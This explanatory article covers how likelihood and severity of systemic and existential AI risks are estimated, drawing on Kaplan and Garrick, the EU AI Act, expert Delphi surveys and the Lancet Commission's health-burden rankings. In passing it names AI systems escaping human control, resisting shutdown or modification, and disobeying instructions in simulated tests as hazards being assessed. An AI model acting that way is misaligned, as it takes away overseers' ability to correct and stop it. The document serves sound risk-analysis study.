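# Assessing systemic and existential risks from AI: how likelihood and severity are estimated and scored

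## What an assessment of systemic or existential AI risk has to measure

Risk assessment for advanced AI is the attempt to estimate how likely AI systems are to cause very large harms, and how bad those harms would be. The harms include human extinction, attacks that kill large numbers of people, AI systems that nobody can reliably stop, and lasting damage to the institutions a society runs on. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments that AI companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024 call on developers to make such assessments. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that these texts leave the method largely open, and that specialists have not agreed on the best current method.

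Most systemic and existential harms from AI have never happened, so their likelihood and severity have to be estimated rather than looked up. An estimate needs to specify the harm, the date by which it might happen, and whether the figure takes safeguards into account. Without these details, nobody could check or use a claim such as "the risk from AI is 5 per cent".

### Scenarios, likelihoods and severities

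Much of the field starts from the definition that two nuclear risk analysts, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), proposed in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. Under this definition, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? The answers form a list in which each line gives a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of the damage *x*. The risk is the whole set of these triplets, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}. AI risk assessments usually call *p* likelihood and *x* severity. Severity can be more than one number, since an analyst can record deaths and lost property separately.

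A hazard, by contrast, is only a source of danger. Kaplan and Garrick's example is the ocean, which is very risky to cross in a rowboat but not in the *Queen Elizabeth*. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats an AI model's abilities as hazards in this sense, because the same knowledge of biology can be used for medical research or to make a weapon.

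Safety standards and the law use a shorter version of the same idea. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many product-safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, as quoted in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). The EU's AI Act defines it in almost the same words (European Commission, *Article 3*). ISO 31000, a general management standard, defines risk more broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as harms. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer the Guide 51 definition for the most capable AI systems because, they argue, the aim there is to protect people.

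The following example, with invented numbers, shows how an assessor can use the list. It covers ten years and assumes that at most one of the three scenarios happens.

| Scenario | Probability | Deaths | Expected deaths | Chance of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attack on hospital computers | 10% | 100 | 10 | 11.01% |
| AI-assisted release of a toxin in a city | 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 1.01% |
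| AI-assisted pandemic | 0.01% | 50,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.01% |

Expected harm is the sum of each scenario's probability times its severity, which here is 10 + 100 + 5,000 = 5,110 deaths. Almost 98 per cent of that comes from the pandemic, which has a probability of one in ten thousand and is the scenario the assessor knows least about. If the pandemic's true probability is ten times lower, the total drops to 610 deaths, and if it is ten times higher, the total rises to 50,110.

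Many engineers equate risk with this product, and TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a teaching text, calls this a common definition. Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of 50 million deaths has the same expected harm as the certain deaths of 5,000 people, but hardly anyone would treat the two alike. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to keep the whole curve, which shows the chance of exceeding each level of damage. The last column of the table gives roughly this curve.

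*Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026) criticizes the triplets from the other side, arguing that they are too vague to calculate with because a bare list does not fix how to combine or compare its entries. The criticism is fair, and the paper's own formula for total expected loss illustrates it. The formula divides the sum by the number of scenarios, which reduces 5,110 to about 1,703. Splitting the pandemic into two variants, each half as likely, would reduce the result again even though the risk is the same. The plain sum would not change, and "expected harm" here always means that sum.

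The list also needs two periods of time. The first is the window in which the event may occur, such as the next ten years, and the second is how long after the event the assessor counts its consequences. The length of the second period can determine the whole result for a dictatorship, though it hardly matters for an explosion.

### Frequency and degree of belief

Kaplan and Garrick distinguish two meanings of "How likely?", frequency and probability. A frequency is the outcome of repeated trials, such as how often a turbine shuts down per year of operation. They use "probability" to mean a degree of belief, a number for how confident someone is given what that person knows. They define the scale using a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has in drawing a number no higher than 632, so someone who gives a horse a 0.632 chance of winning tomorrow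 is as confident in the horse as in drawing one of those coupons.

Frequency gives no usable probability for an event that can happen only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes this as the problem of the single case. If a coin is tossed only once, its frequency of heads is either 1 or 0, whatever its bias. Human extinction has a frequency of zero so far, and nobody would be left to count it if it happened. A 5 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 therefore has to be a degree of belief.

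Many AI harms, however, such as AI-assisted fraud and hacking, happen often enough for an assessor to count cases. For repeated events, *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) proposes a mixed format called "probability of frequency". The event has a real rate that nobody knows exactly, so the analyst draws a curve showing how credible each possible rate is. For a one-shot undertaking, such as Kaplan's example of a mission to Mars, the analyst states only a degree of confidence.

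Kaplan and Garrick treated a degree of belief as more than an opinion. They followed the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that two rational people with exactly the same information must arrive at the same probabilities. Many philosophers reject this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places at one end of a spectrum. On views towards the other end, two people can disagree widely about the same evidence and both be rational, as long as each person's probabilities follow the rules of probability and change correctly with new evidence.

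Sharing information does not seem to bring assessors to agreement about rare catastrophes. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) survey attempts to quantify the likelihood of extinction and global collapse in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*. They describe two published estimates of the chance that laboratory work on influenza would start a pandemic, which used the same simple model but differed by a factor of more than ten million. Part of the trouble is choosing a reference class, the set of cases used for comparison. An assessor who thinks of advanced AI as one more industrial technology will start from a very different number than one who thinks of it as a new kind of weapon. This problem is usually raised against the view of probability as frequency, but Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the degree-of-belief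 view also suffer from it.

Degrees of belief still have the advantage that anyone who states one owes reasons for it, and others can challenge those reasons. Beard and colleagues warn that data on existential risk are so sparse that much of the result can depend on the starting guess, whereas in most sciences the data soon outweigh it.

### Existential, catastrophic, systemic and institutional

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Under this definition, a disaster from which humanity recovers is not existential, however many people it kills. Beard and colleagues deliberately use the term more broadly, to include the collapse of civilisation and any major catastrophe that people commonly associate with extinction. Two estimates of "existential risk" may therefore concern quite different events.

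Catastrophic harm is harm above a framework's highest threshold, which varies between frameworks. Chin sets the threshold at several million deaths or severe disruption of the world's social and political order, and counts existential risks as a subset of catastrophic ones.

"Systemic" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In finance, it refers to harm that spreads from one institution to others. When a bank fails, the banks that lent to it take losses and some of them fail too, so the total damage is far larger than the original default. Chin gives an example from trade, in which a minor disruption to a tightly optimised supply chain sets off feedback loops and a disproportionately large collapse. Beard and colleagues find the same mechanism in global catastrophes generally, where something triggers the disaster, a systemic collapse spreads it worldwide, and people fail to take adequate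 steps against it. Systemic risk in this sense describes how harm spreads without specifying how large it is.

Article 3(65) of the EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the businesses that build on a model and those that use what they build. Karathanasis, in *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP for GPAI*, criticises the wording because "high-impact" and "significant impact" are so similar that a reader can lose track of whether the text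 concerns the source of the risk or the extent of its effects. Under a literal reading, a capability that counts as high-impact this year can also stop counting when better models appear, although it is no less dangerous.

A voluntary Code of Practice makes the law more concrete. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it obliges the companies that sign to assess four risks in every case:

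- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and accidents;
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning help with large and sophisticated attacks on computer systems;
- harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

Signatories must look for further risks. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office would begin enforcing the Act's rules for such models on that date.

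Institutional risk is the risk of damage to the bodies and practices a society depends on, such as elections, courts, markets and shared sources of fact. It overlaps with systemic risk in the sense of risk that spreads, since one weakened institution strains others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates decisive systemic risks from accumulative ones, and most of the accumulative risks it lists are institutional: the erosion of shared knowledge, the concentration of power, mass unemployment, the lock-in of one set of values, and enfeeblement, in which people come to depend on AI and lose their own abilities.

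### Risk before safeguards, after them, and compared with what exists

Kaplan and Garrick expressed risk, in a partly symbolic equation, as hazard divided by safeguards. Adding safeguards reduces the risk but never eliminates it. AI risk assessors therefore distinguish inherent risk, which exists before any safeguards, from residual risk, which remains after them. They also consider marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists without it.

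Suppose a new AI model could help attackers carry out a biological attack that would kill 10,000 people. The figures are again invented. If the company released the model without protections, the probability of an attack would be 1 per cent a year, so the inherent risk is 100 expected deaths a year. Refusals, monitoring and identity checks lower the probability to 0.4 per cent, so the residual risk is 40 expected deaths. If the company had never released the model, attackers would still have textbooks, search engines and older models, and the probability would be 0.3 per cent, or 30 expected deaths. The marginal risk of the protected model is the difference between 40 and 30, or 10 expected deaths. A company that publishes the 10 and a critic who publishes the 100 may therefore agree on the facts and differ only in which risk they report.

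Marginal risk has a weakness that the other two do not share, which is that it falls when the baseline rises. Suppose a rival releases an equally capable model with no protections. The baseline rises from 0.3 to about 1 per cent, and the marginal risk from the first company's model shrinks to almost nothing, although the country is in more danger than before. If several developers measure themselves against one another, each can truthfully report a negligible marginal risk.

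### Three cases

The definitions come apart when one tries them on particular futures. In the table, "catastrophic" uses Chin's threshold.

| | AI-assisted pandemic that kills 50 million | Permanent AI-backed dictatorship without mass death | Slow loss of human influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential | No, unless humanity never recovers | Yes, if worldwide and truly permanent | Yes, if the loss is drastic and irreversible |
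| Catastrophic | Yes, by deaths | Yes, by political disruption | Probably, but from no clear date |
| Systemic (spread) | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Systemic (EU law) | Yes, if the danger is specific to the most advanced models | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Institutional | Only as a consequence | Yes | Yes |

The pandemic's fifty million deaths would be roughly 0.6 per cent of the world's population, which is far from extinction. It counts as existential only in the loose sense, or if the disruption sets off a collapse that humanity never reverses. Biological attack is one of the Code's four risks, but the legal definition still depends on which model helped the attackers. If a much older model would have helped them just as much, the risk is hardly specific to high-impact capabilities, whatever the death toll.

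The dictatorship causes few deaths, so an assessor who measures severity in deaths alone will score it near zero. Yet if it covers the world and never ends, it meets the strict definition of existential risk, which the pandemic does not. Permanence is also the hardest part to assess, and an assessor who counts consequences for only ten years after the takeover will leave out all the later harm. None of the Code's four risks quite describes this case. Manipulation could be one of the regime's tools, and loss of control does not fit if the dictator controls the AI. The Code lists concentration of power only among the examples that companies should consider when looking for further risks.

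In the slow case, which some writers call gradual disempowerment, people hand over one decision after another to AI systems until they can no longer take those decisions back. Chin lists gradual loss of control separately from the sudden kind. The Code's "loss of control" refers to people's control over a model, but in the slow case people as a whole could lose their say even if every model obeyed its owner. Because gradual disempowerment doesn't happen on a particular day, an assessor can't estimate how likely it is by 2050 without first choosing a marker, such as governments no longer being able to reverse economic decisions that AI systems have made. Much of the dispute will then be about which marker to use.

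### Assessing for a decision

A pragmatic assessment informs a pending decision using the evidence available at the time. Kaplan and Garrick thought every risk analysis should do this. In their view, no risk is acceptable in isolation, and an analysis should compare the costs, benefits and risks of the available options. A rough estimate can be enough for that comparison. In the biological example, one more safeguard might lower the yearly probability from 0.4 to 0.35 per cent, preventing 5 expected deaths a year. If that estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true figure is between 0.5 and 50. If the safeguard costs very little, the company should install it even at the low end of that range, but if it costs a billion dollars, the company needs a better estimate.

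There are two obstacles to getting one. The more obvious is the lack of a track record. Critics of the large American reactor study of 1975 said they worried less about the accidents on its list than about those its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick replied that every alternative to building reactors has the same gap, and that an analyst can add a line for "other" scenarios and estimate its probability from the fact that none has occurred so far. This reply is weaker for AI. The gaps are probably not equal when one option is to release a new kind of system and the other is to wait. A few years without a disaster are also weak evidence of safety. Even if the yearly chance of a disaster were 20 per cent, three years without one would be slightly more likely than not (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), and the systems of three years ago were much less capable than today's. *Dark Speculation*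 (2025) compares estimates based only on observed outcomes with estimates that also draw on imagined scenarios, and finds that the first kind is systematically biased. It proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and another price them, as insurers do, and that they repeat the process many times.

The other obstacle is that no one can safely run a full-scale test. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can specify in advance most of the ways their machines fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that the same is not true of general-purpose AI in open-ended surroundings. Assessors also can't find out by trial whether a model would help a stranger start a pandemic, or whether people could regain control of an escaped system, because the trial would itself cause the disaster. Beard and colleagues quote Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions do not allow experimental verification,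 "at least not more than once". Assessors instead run smaller tests, such as whether a model answers a virologist's questions correctly or disobeys instructions in a simulated office, and then have to infer the probability of a catastrophe from the results.

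## Putting severity on a scale

To compare a pandemic with a dictatorship or a financial crash, an assessor needs a common measure of severity. AI assessments often use a graded scale, with a description and some example figures for each level. Public-health researchers instead convert every harm into one unit, years of healthy life lost. A large study of each kind appeared in 2026, and both run into difficulty with the largest harms.

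### Five levels, from negligible to catastrophic

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts how severe 24 kinds of AI risk could become in the five years from late 2025. The experts spread their probability for each risk over five levels, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Each level has anchors, which are example harms that fix its meaning. The top three levels have these anchors for physical harm and money:

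| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

The anchors are verbal for harms that can't be counted in deaths or dollars. One level 5 anchor is "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", where lock-in means a regime that nobody can remove. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, lists ten areas of harm: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. Reaching the top threshold in any one area is enough for level 5.

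The areas come from a harm taxonomy that CSET, the Georgetown research centre, drew up to classify AI incidents, and from later work by the researcher Simon Mylius. Saeri and colleagues call it the best rubric they could find. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate reported incidents on a related scale, which covers the same ten areas and three more: psychological harm, child sexual exploitation, and epistemic harm, meaning damage to what people know and believe. The expert study has no epistemic category, so its experts had to score false information by its effects on something else, such as democratic norms. They still rated it among the five most severe risks. According to the tracker's documentation, a scale for single incidents misses harms that build up over many events, such as workers losing their jobs.

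The rubric also doesn't cover harm to animals or AI systems. The study included AI welfare among its risks, and experts were told to adapt the human-rights column to rate it. Several said their ratings reflected confusion about the framing more than a view of how much the risk matters.

The anchors are not well matched. A loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic", at least on the figures in the paper's main text. The implied exchange rate between lives and money also changes between levels. The top of level 3 pairs 99 casualties with $100 million, or about $1 million each, while the threshold of level 5 pairs a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 each. Because $100 billion is less than a thousandth of annual world output, an expert who thinks mainly about money will reach level 5 much sooner than one who thinks about deaths. Saeri and colleagues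 acknowledge that some experts may have focused on money, since financial harm is easier to quantify.

Averaging the levels is also a problem because it assumes that the steps between them are equal. For example, a risk that is certain to cause level 3 harm and a risk with an even chance of level 1 or level 5 harm both average 3. But the first causes at most 99 casualties, while the second causes at least 500,000 expected deaths if its level 5 harm is measured in deaths. In a milder case from the study, dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers tied at an average of 3.49, although the experts thought dangerous capabilities were noticeably more likely to cause a catastrophe.

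### One million deaths and eight billion

Level 5 has no upper limit, so a pandemic that kills 2 million people gets the same score as human extinction, which would kill more than 8 billion. A safeguard that turned an otherwise certain extinction into a disaster with 2 million deaths would save more than 99.9 per cent of humanity, but the severity score would still be 5.

This ceiling makes the results hard to use for existential risk. If experts give a risk a 20 per cent chance of reaching level 5, nearly all of that could be for financial losses of a few hundred billion dollars, or several percentage points could be for extinction. Readers cannot tell which from the published figure, and two experts who picture different disasters can give identical answers.

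An obvious fix is to add levels, for example one for 1 million to 100 million deaths, one for everything above that short of extinction, and one for extinction itself, but survey designers may have reasons not to. Five probabilities for each of 24 risks in two scenarios already make 240 numbers, and every new level adds 48. Experts also have little evidence on whether a disaster that has never happened would kill 50 million people or 500 million, so the extra detail might be mostly noise. And for some decisions the scale's ceiling doesn't matter. MIT argues that most established frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, and a government that accepts this has reason to act however far the harm might exceed the threshold for catastrophe.

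The defence fails when the government has to choose between measures. Funding the screening of synthetic DNA orders and funding the protection of banks from AI-assisted hacking may each reduce the chance of a level 5 disaster by one percentage point. The choice then depends on how far each disaster would exceed the level 5 threshold. A scale meant for existential risks should at least give extinction its own level.

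### Is a dictatorship as bad as a million deaths?

Placing two harms on the same level implies that they are about equally bad. Saeri and colleagues doubt their own rubric here. It puts authoritarian lock-in on the same level as 1 million deaths, but they suggest lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

A rough calculation supports their doubt. Suppose a dictatorship covers 8 billion people for 50 years, which makes 400 billion years of life. A million deaths, at 50 lost years each, take away 50 million years. The two harms are equal if the regime makes each year of life 0.0125 per cent worse, which is like losing about one hour a year. If it makes life 1 per cent worse, the harm equals 80 million deaths. Many people already live under authoritarian governments and would lose less, but even if only a quarter of humanity were affected, a 1 per cent loss would equal 20 million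 deaths.

The calculation leaves out any harm after the fiftieth year, which may be most of the harm if nobody can remove the regime. It also shows that the two outcomes in the anchor differ greatly in severity. A global collapse of democracy could reverse within a generation, as some national collapses have, but lock-in is permanent by definition.

Some people will object to the method itself, perhaps because they think that losing political freedom is a different kind of wrong and that no number of slightly worse years is as bad as a death. An assessor who agrees can report severity as a profile that lists deaths and damage to democracy separately. That is honest, but whoever has to divide a budget between the two must still decide how to weigh them.

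### Counting healthy years

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health put severity on a single scale by measuring only health. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, reported on the launch of its findings in Berlin in October 2026. The commission's co-chairs were Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, known for its estimates of the global burden of disease.

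Severity can be measured in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost. A death adds the years that the person could still have expected to live. An illness adds the years spent ill, multiplied by a weight between 0 for full health and 1 for a state as bad as death. Someone who dies at 40 and could have expected to reach 90 loses 50 DALYs, and someone who lives for 20 years with a condition weighted at 0.2 loses 4. COVID-19 caused a total loss of roughly 500 million DALYs, according to Kanem.

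According to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, the commission ranked threats not by total burden but by "cumulative expected amenable" DALYs from 2025 to 2100, which are the difference between a plausible best and a plausible worst scenario for each threat. "Amenable" means that policy could prevent the loss. Suppose one disease causes 30 billion DALYs in its worst scenario and 28 billion in its best, while another causes 12 billion and 2 billion. The second ranks far higher, with 10 billion against 2 billion, although it is the smaller problem in both scenarios. This suits a health minister deciding where to spend money, but a threat that nobody knows how to reduce will score low however severe it is.

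The researchers examined hundreds of possible threats in 204 countries and territories and kept 17. Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026) gave these figures for six of them:

| Threat | Avoidable DALYs, 2025–2100 |
|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 billion |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 billion |
| Income inequality | 13.8 billion |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 billion |
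| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 billion |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion |

The climate figure compares warming of about 1.8°C with 4.4°C and covers only direct damage that researchers can measure today, such as deaths from extreme heat. It excludes drought and displacement. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, adds that obesity here includes poor diet and low physical activity, and that the rows should not be added together because one person's ill health can count under several threats. For scale, the commission's baseline forecast for all disease and injury in the period is 246 billion DALYs.

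The commission nevertheless placed malicious AI and nuclear conflict above obesity. It arranged the threats as a pyramid and reserved the top tier for those that could cause human extinction by 2100. The only two that qualified were malicious AI, which includes the use of AI to create biological weapons, and nuclear war followed by famine. Fifteen major catastrophic threats, each with more than a billion avoidable DALYs, are below them.

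The commission left out asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes as too improbable before 2100. It also left out mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, against which immune systems might have little defence. Nobody has made such an organism, and the commission considered it too early to quantify the danger. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, the summary of an interview with Murray, describes malicious AI as a "wildcard" that the commission had to take into account.

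The case for ranking AI but not mirror life looks weak. Neither has caused a mass-casualty disaster, so there is no record from which to calculate a rate for either. One difference is that forecasters had already estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Leaving mirror life out may be more honest than inventing a figure, but a reader who sees only the ranking will treat the omitted risk as zero.

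### How a rare disaster rivals a common disease

According to Anderson, the commission took its estimates of extinction risk from a 2022 forecasting tournament. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, put the chance of AI-driven extinction by 2100 at 0.4 per cent, and AI specialists put it at 3 per cent.

An assessor turns such odds into a burden by multiplying them by the healthy years that extinction would destroy. If 10 billion people are alive when the disaster happens and each loses 50 healthy years, extinction causes 500 billion DALYs, about twice the forecast burden of all disease and injury up to 2100. The population and healthy-years figures are only illustrative and do not come from the commission. The last row uses a personal estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, that AI has a more than 10 per cent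 chance of killing everyone within a decade.

| Chance of extinction | Expected DALYs | Equivalent in COVID-19 pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (superforecasters) | 2 billion | 4 |
| 3% (AI specialists) | 15 billion | 30 |
| 10% (Hubinger, as a minimum) | 50 billion | 100 |

On these inputs, AI overtakes obesity when the chance of extinction passes 4.6 per cent. Informed people's estimates of that chance differ by a factor of 25 or more, so the comparison depends on whose estimate is used. The same is true of engineered pathogens. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, an analysis of the same tournament, gives a median chance of extinction from them of 0.01 per cent among superforecasters and 1 per cent among specialists in biological risk. The superforecasters' figure yields 50 million DALYs, well below the commission's one-billion threshold, while the specialists' figure yields 5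 billion, well above it.

The commission's reported figure of 10.4 billion DALYs could have been calculated in several ways. A 2.1 per cent chance of losing 500 billion DALYs would give about that number. So would multiplying 400 billion DALYs (8 billion people losing 50 years each) by the difference between 3 per cent and 0.4 per cent, though that match may be a coincidence. A third possibility is that the figure also includes disasters that fall short of extinction. Readers need to know which calculation was used before relying on the figure.

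The forecasters' 3 per cent also seems to cover a wider event than the commission's category, which is malicious AI. "AI-driven" extinction could include a system escaping human control without anyone intending harm. If much of the 3 per cent comes from loss of control, the figure is too high for malicious use alone, and the ranking has no row for loss of control.

Kaplan and Garrick's objection to expected harm applies here too, since people will almost certainly lose billions of healthy years to obesity, while the specialists' odds imply a 97% chance of no extinction. Europa Press reports that preventing nuclear conflict could avoid about 133 million deaths, but this figure is also an average weighted by probability, and an actual war might kill far fewer people or far more.

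### People who would never be born

DALYs count only losses to people who fall ill or die. If humanity became extinct in 2050, they would include the years lost by everyone alive then, but nothing for the people who would have been born later. Extinction would even lower the DALYs projected for the following decades, because it would remove the ordinary ill health forecast for those years. The commission's results for education show a milder form of this effect. Dockrill reports that better education reduces the projected burden partly by improving health and partly by slowing population growth, which leaves fewer people to become ill.

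Many philosophers think this misses most of what is bad about extinction. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He argued that the step from 99 per cent to everyone is a much greater loss than the step from peace to 99 per cent, because it also removes all the later generations that the survivors could have founded.

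Suppose, again for illustration, that 100 million people would be born each year and each would have 70 healthy years. Each year of births that extinction prevents then adds 7 billion lost years to the original 500 billion.

| Who counts | Healthy years lost in an extinction | Expected loss at 0.4% | Expected loss at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive at the time | 500 billion | 2 billion | 15 billion |
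| Also the next 100 years of births | 1,200 billion | 4.8 billion | 36 billion |
| Also the next 1,000 years of births | 7,500 billion | 30 billion | 225 billion |
| Also the next million years of births | about 7 million billion | 28,000 billion | 210,000 billion |

If a century of births is included, AI exceeds obesity's 23.1 billion on the specialists' probability estimates but not on the superforecasters'. If a thousand years of births are included, it exceeds obesity on both. Obesity's total would hardly change, since it prevents few births. Education might rank lower, because the slower population growth that counted in its favour would now count as a loss. Asteroids would return to the list. If the chance of an extinction-level strike before 2100 were one in a million, the expected loss would be 500,000 healthy years counting only the living, and about 7 billion counting a million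 years of births.

The main argument against counting these people is that they do not exist and, if extinction happens, never will. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and failing to create a happy person wrongs nobody. Extinction is still a disaster on this view, because of the deaths and because it ruins projects that living people care about, but its severity stays near the first row of the table. Awkwardly, the view also implies that if everyone agreed to have no children, and nobody minded, there would be little to regret in the end of humanity. Most people do find that outcome regrettable, although they disagree on how much.

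An assessor who counts future people has to decide how far ahead to look. Economists usually discount later benefits, and at 1 per cent a year an endless series of losses of 7 billion is worth 700 billion today, the same as counting a hundred years of births in full. But at that rate a life 500 years from now counts for less than a hundredth of a present one, which is hard to defend on the basis of date alone. A better reason for discounting is that humanity might end anyway. If other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, the expected future is about 1,000 years long, so the third row applies. Removing any one danger is therefore worth less when the others are greater, because the survivors would have a shorter expected future.

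The fourth row also raises a practical problem, because its stakes are so large that a probability of one in 100,000 is enough to outweigh any other threat on the commission's list. Nobody can reliably estimate so small a probability for a disaster that has never happened. A health ministry that ranked threats this way would stop responding to evidence about anything except extinction. It would also be assuming that life in the distant future is worth living, which might not be true under a permanent dictatorship.

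The commission's pyramid puts malicious AI and nuclear conflict above obesity because they could end humanity, but leaves their DALYs lower than obesity's. It therefore avoids choosing a row. It shows a minister that extinction is a separate kind of loss, but not how many billions of healthy years to give up for a slightly smaller chance of extinction.

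## Where the probabilities come from: expert judgement and forecasting

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe are judgements, not measurements. Some come from individuals, and others come from panels or tournaments with rules meant to improve the result. Beard and colleagues examined 66 sources that discuss the likelihood of existential hazards, from asteroids to nuclear war. The estimate rested at least partly on someone's opinion in 45 per cent of all the sources and in every source on AI.

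### Ten sources of a number

Beard and colleagues rated ten methods on their rigour (how well they use the little evidence there is) and on how well they handle uncertainty.

| Source of the probability | Main weakness | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract arguments, such as the doomsday argument | The result depends almost entirely on the assumptions | Very low | Very low |
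| Extrapolation from past events, and simple models | Conditions change, and nobody survives an extinction to record it | Low | Low |
| Fault trees, diagrams of how small failures combine into a large one | They cope badly with causes that influence one another | Medium | Low |
| Bayesian networks, which include those influences | They need a probability for every link, and starting guesses dominate when evidence is thin | High to medium | High |
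| Large scientific models adapted to extreme cases | Their builders did not design them for catastrophes | High | High |
| One person's opinion | Overconfidence, often without stated reasons | Low to medium | Very low |
| Surveys that average many opinions | Respondents may share the same biases | Medium | Low |
| Averages that give better forecasters more weight | Nobody has a track record on extinctions | Low to medium | Low |
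| Structured elicitation, such as a Delphi study | The choice of panel, and pressure to agree | High to medium | Medium |
| Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes | Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out | Medium | Low |

The doomsday argument produces a precise figure from almost no evidence. One version assumes that the present is a random moment in human history, so there is a 2.5 per cent chance that it falls in the last fortieth of that history. If it doesn't, the remaining time is at least a thirty-ninth of the time already past, or roughly 5,100 years for a species about 200,000 years old. Humanity would therefore have less than a 2.5 per cent chance of dying out in the next 5,100 years. Another version gives a 20 per cent chance of dying out within a century.

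Multiplying the median answers to two survey questions also may not give the median of respondents' overall estimates. Suppose three respondents put the chance of superintelligent AI at 90, 50 and 10 per cent, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 1, 50 and 90 per cent respectively. Both medians are 50 per cent, and their product is 25 per cent. But the respondents' overall estimates are 0.9, 25 and 9 per cent, so the median is 9 per cent. A reader who multiplies two published medians can easily get a number that hardly any respondent believes.

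The best-rated method is to adapt a large scientific model. Such models exist for influenza and the climate, but not for AI. Beard and colleagues recommended structured elicitation for AI instead, because most existing figures came from loosely designed surveys.

### How a Delphi study works

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi technique in the 1950s. It is a way for specialists to learn from each other's reasons without meeting, and it usually runs as follows:

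1. The organisers choose a panel and define the events and the period.
2. Each member answers alone and gives reasons.
3. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons. In the classic form, members whose answers lie far from the rest must defend them.
4. Members change their answers or keep them.
5. The organisers repeat the last two steps if necessary and then combine the final answers.

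Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the others by reputation. Members still face pressure to agree because they can see where the majority stands, and a panel that shares a mistaken assumption may become surer of it. A newer variant, the IDEA protocol, does not seek consensus. Members argue openly and then submit their final estimates in private.

Saeri and colleagues ran their three rounds in September, October and November 2025. Of the 272 experts, who came from 37 countries, 214 completed all three. Each needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. In the later rounds, the experts saw charts of the panel's answers, other panellists' comments and, for the severity questions, an AI-written summary of those comments. The survey form also came pre-filled with each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but probably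 made it easier to leave them unchanged.

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among the five severity levels. An expert who put 10 points on negligible, 20 on minor, 35 on substantial, 25 on severe and 10 on catastrophic was giving a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The experts did this once for "business as usual", in which organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts. MIT FutureTech has published the wording of the question.

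### What the panel expected by 2030

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm, the top level of the severity scale. The five risks with the highest average severity were these:

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
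| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | between 5% and 10% |

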